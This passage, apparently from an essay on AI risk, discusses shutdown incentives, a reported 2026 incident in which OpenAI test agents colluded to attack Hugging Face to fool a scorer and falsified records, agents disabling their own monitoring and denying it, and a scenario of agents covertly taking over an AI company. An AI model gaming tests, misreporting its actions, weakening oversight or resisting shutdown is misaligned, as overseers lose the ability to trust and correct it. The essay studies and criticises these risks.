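A machine that cares only about the user's points therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone. But if it is certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by asking. If the user makes the wrong decision a fraction *q* of the time, letting the user decide is worth 6 − 10*q*. This falls below 2 once *q* exceeds 40%, and then even a machine with good intentions would do better to ignore its user. People who can no longer follow AI research would make more such mistakes, so weaker oversight could give even a well-intentioned machine a reason to resist being switched off.

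No one knows how to give a language model exactly the goal that Russell's remedy requires. Omohundro's argument also applies less well to today's models, because they don't start with a clear goal and calculate how to achieve it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that staying in operation could be useful for many objectives, but whether a system resists intervention depends on the system and its constraints. For example, an agent trained to stop when asked may do so even if continuing would serve its objective.

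Resistance to shutdown could also spread without any planning. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, describes the worry that if AI systems could copy themselves, those best at acquiring money and compute would grow fastest. Systems that people could easily shut down would become rarer, much as susceptible bacteria do when exposed to an antibiotic. This would require systems to copy themselves without permission and with some variation, which nobody has seen happen on any scale outside a laboratory.

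### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone in isolated environments, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized channel, exchanging more than 70,000 messages in under a week. Most of the trouble came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

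Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra were two of the three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 700 of the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face as part of an attempt to cheat on the test. Within hours the agents had found a way to get the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to detect this. Most of those that took part in the attack were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

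Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. One stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then resumed when another agent told it to proceed. Several risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. This fits poorly with a simple drive for self-preservation, although Omohundro's argument requires only that systems protect whatever serves their goals. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained a false entry.

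OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and gives several causes. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat. The tests included 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a problem that seemed impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which would have made such attacks over 100 times less likely, and without its current monitoring system, which would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

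People also missed warnings. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but those handling a related security incident in early July did not realize how serious this was. OpenAI discovered the attack only on July 19, after an alert, more than seven weeks after the first warning. If AI research were going ten times as fast, those seven weeks would have brought well over a year of progress at the old pace.

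### How close the attack came to a takeover

Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, try to align them with the group's interests, and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of future AI development. If governments and armies depended on these systems by then, the group could seize power.

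Cotra's scenario needs all three routes: people fail to notice the operation, newer models take on its aims, and the group defends itself against removal. The story is coherent, but "more than 50% of the way" describes how alarming the incident was and isn't a probability. The later steps also require much more than the agents managed in July. The agents would have to stay hidden for months while people looked for them, and keep a shared aim beyond a single test. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she replies that they were trying to fool a scoring program and could easily have tried to fool people instead.

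### The other incidents of 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine *Information Age*, reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

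In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. These cases involved far fewer agents than the Hugging Face attack but bear more directly on control, because a company that relies on monitoring to catch misbehavior can't let the agents decide when to weaken it.

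The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only incidents that someone noticed.

None of these incidents needed recursive self-improvement. People had trained the models and set the tasks, and the agents did not build a better model. The incidents were also limited, and OpenAI regained control of its systems. The incidents therefore provide no evidence that AI progress is about to explode, but they support the last claim in the singularity argument, that capable systems may act against what people want. They also weaken the common assumption that only a superhuman AI could cause such incidents.

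Critics have a good case that OpenAI was careless, since it had working safeguards and did not use them. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Carelessness is also one way people could lose control. Safeguards are useful only if companies apply them under pressure, including to internal models.

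### Whether an AI would want a successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI aware of the risk would avoid improving itself until it had solved alignment. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make it share their goals. An AI considering whether to build a more capable successor would have the same problem, because a successor with different goals might defeat or replace it.

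Salib's argument uses one of Omohundro's own premises. A system that acts to protect its goals has a reason to avoid creating a successor that doesn't share them. This makes a secret, self-directed intelligence explosion less likely than many stories about AI assume.

This argument is much weaker against the process now under way at AI companies, where people choose to build the successor and the AI helps because they ask it to. An AI with no opinion about its successors would do this work, and so would one that follows instructions despite its doubts. Understanding the danger isn't enough to stop the work, since many AI researchers fear what they are building and continue because they expect others to build it anyway. An AI might also find alignment easier than people do. It could start from a copy of its own weights, and the owl experiments suggest that traits pass most readily between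 models with the same starting point.

An AI that objected to building its successor could refuse openly, which would be useful to the company. It could also quietly do the work badly or try to pass its own goals on to the successor. If Salib's argument is right, the AI would have a motive to do any of these.

### Institutions and slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and work around it. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and getting hospitals, banks and governments to rely on those products takes longer still. Safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes are most dangerous.

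Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people don't give it access to money, weapons or important computers. People can control such a system without outwitting it. They can limit its permissions, watch what it does, require approval for risky actions and build in ways to stop it, as they already do with other dangerous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. They also think businesses will want this control, because a system that nobody can control isn't a good product.

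OpenAI's incidents support part of this view, since ordinary safeguards would have greatly reduced the danger in July. But they also show that a company can fail to apply such safeguards even when it has strong commercial reasons to do so.

Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model the day it is ready. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The kind of hidden operation Cotra fears could begin in such a company even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the end of her scenario, where the AIs need governments and armies to depend on them. If governments and armies adopt AI slowly and cautiously, an AI that controlled a software company would still be far from controlling a country.

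### Using AI to speed up alignment research

If AI speeds up AI research, it might also speed up safety research. Oversight would then keep up, because the tools for it would improve as fast as AI does. Some evidence supports this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

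All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again, much like agents that make code run faster. Deciding which safety research is worth doing is harder. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested this by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time, so even experts often differ.

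Someone flipping a coin on 92 pairs would score 60% or better about one time in 25, so the best model's result is only weak evidence of skill. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test and found that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance. Models' judgment about safety research doesn't seem to have improved along with their skill at mathematics and programming.

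Faster AI research could be more dangerous because AI agents can't lower the score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure. If AI speeds up work on capabilities and on measurable safety problems, known failures may become less common while new kinds appear faster than people learn to recognize them. Conitzer notes that leading models have produced several safety failures in the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated.

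Conitzer also sees a contradiction in fully automating alignment research. If people hand over all of it, building the AI that takes over the research is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without further help. He welcomes some assistance from AI and thinks an automated process would be better than nothing, but he calls relying on it for safety a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football. His criticism applies to handing over everything at once. A company could instead use AI for the measurable parts and leave people to choose the problems and check the results, though human judgment would then limit the pace of safety research.

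### Christiano and the confident skeptics

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made chatbots useful. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports his reasoning that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

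At the other extreme, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction from AI and blames the July attack on bad engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents and misuse seriously but doubt that AI will become uncontrollable.

The Hugging Face attack closely fits Christiano's description of the danger, since the agents broke into another company's computers to satisfy a scoring program. It is good evidence for the first part of his argument, that training can produce systems which pursue scores in harmful ways. The evidence for a takeover within three years is much weaker. Whether one happens that soon depends on how quickly such systems become able to hide from people looking for them, and on whether companies keep giving them the access they would need.

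LeCun's position requires more confidence than the evidence supports. His explanation of the attack may be right, but bad engineering at a leading company is a reason for concern, and his predictions about what language models can't do have fared poorly in 2026. Someone could reject Christiano's three-year estimate and still think the risk is high enough to justify slowing down, because people would need time to find out whether Christiano or LeCun was right.
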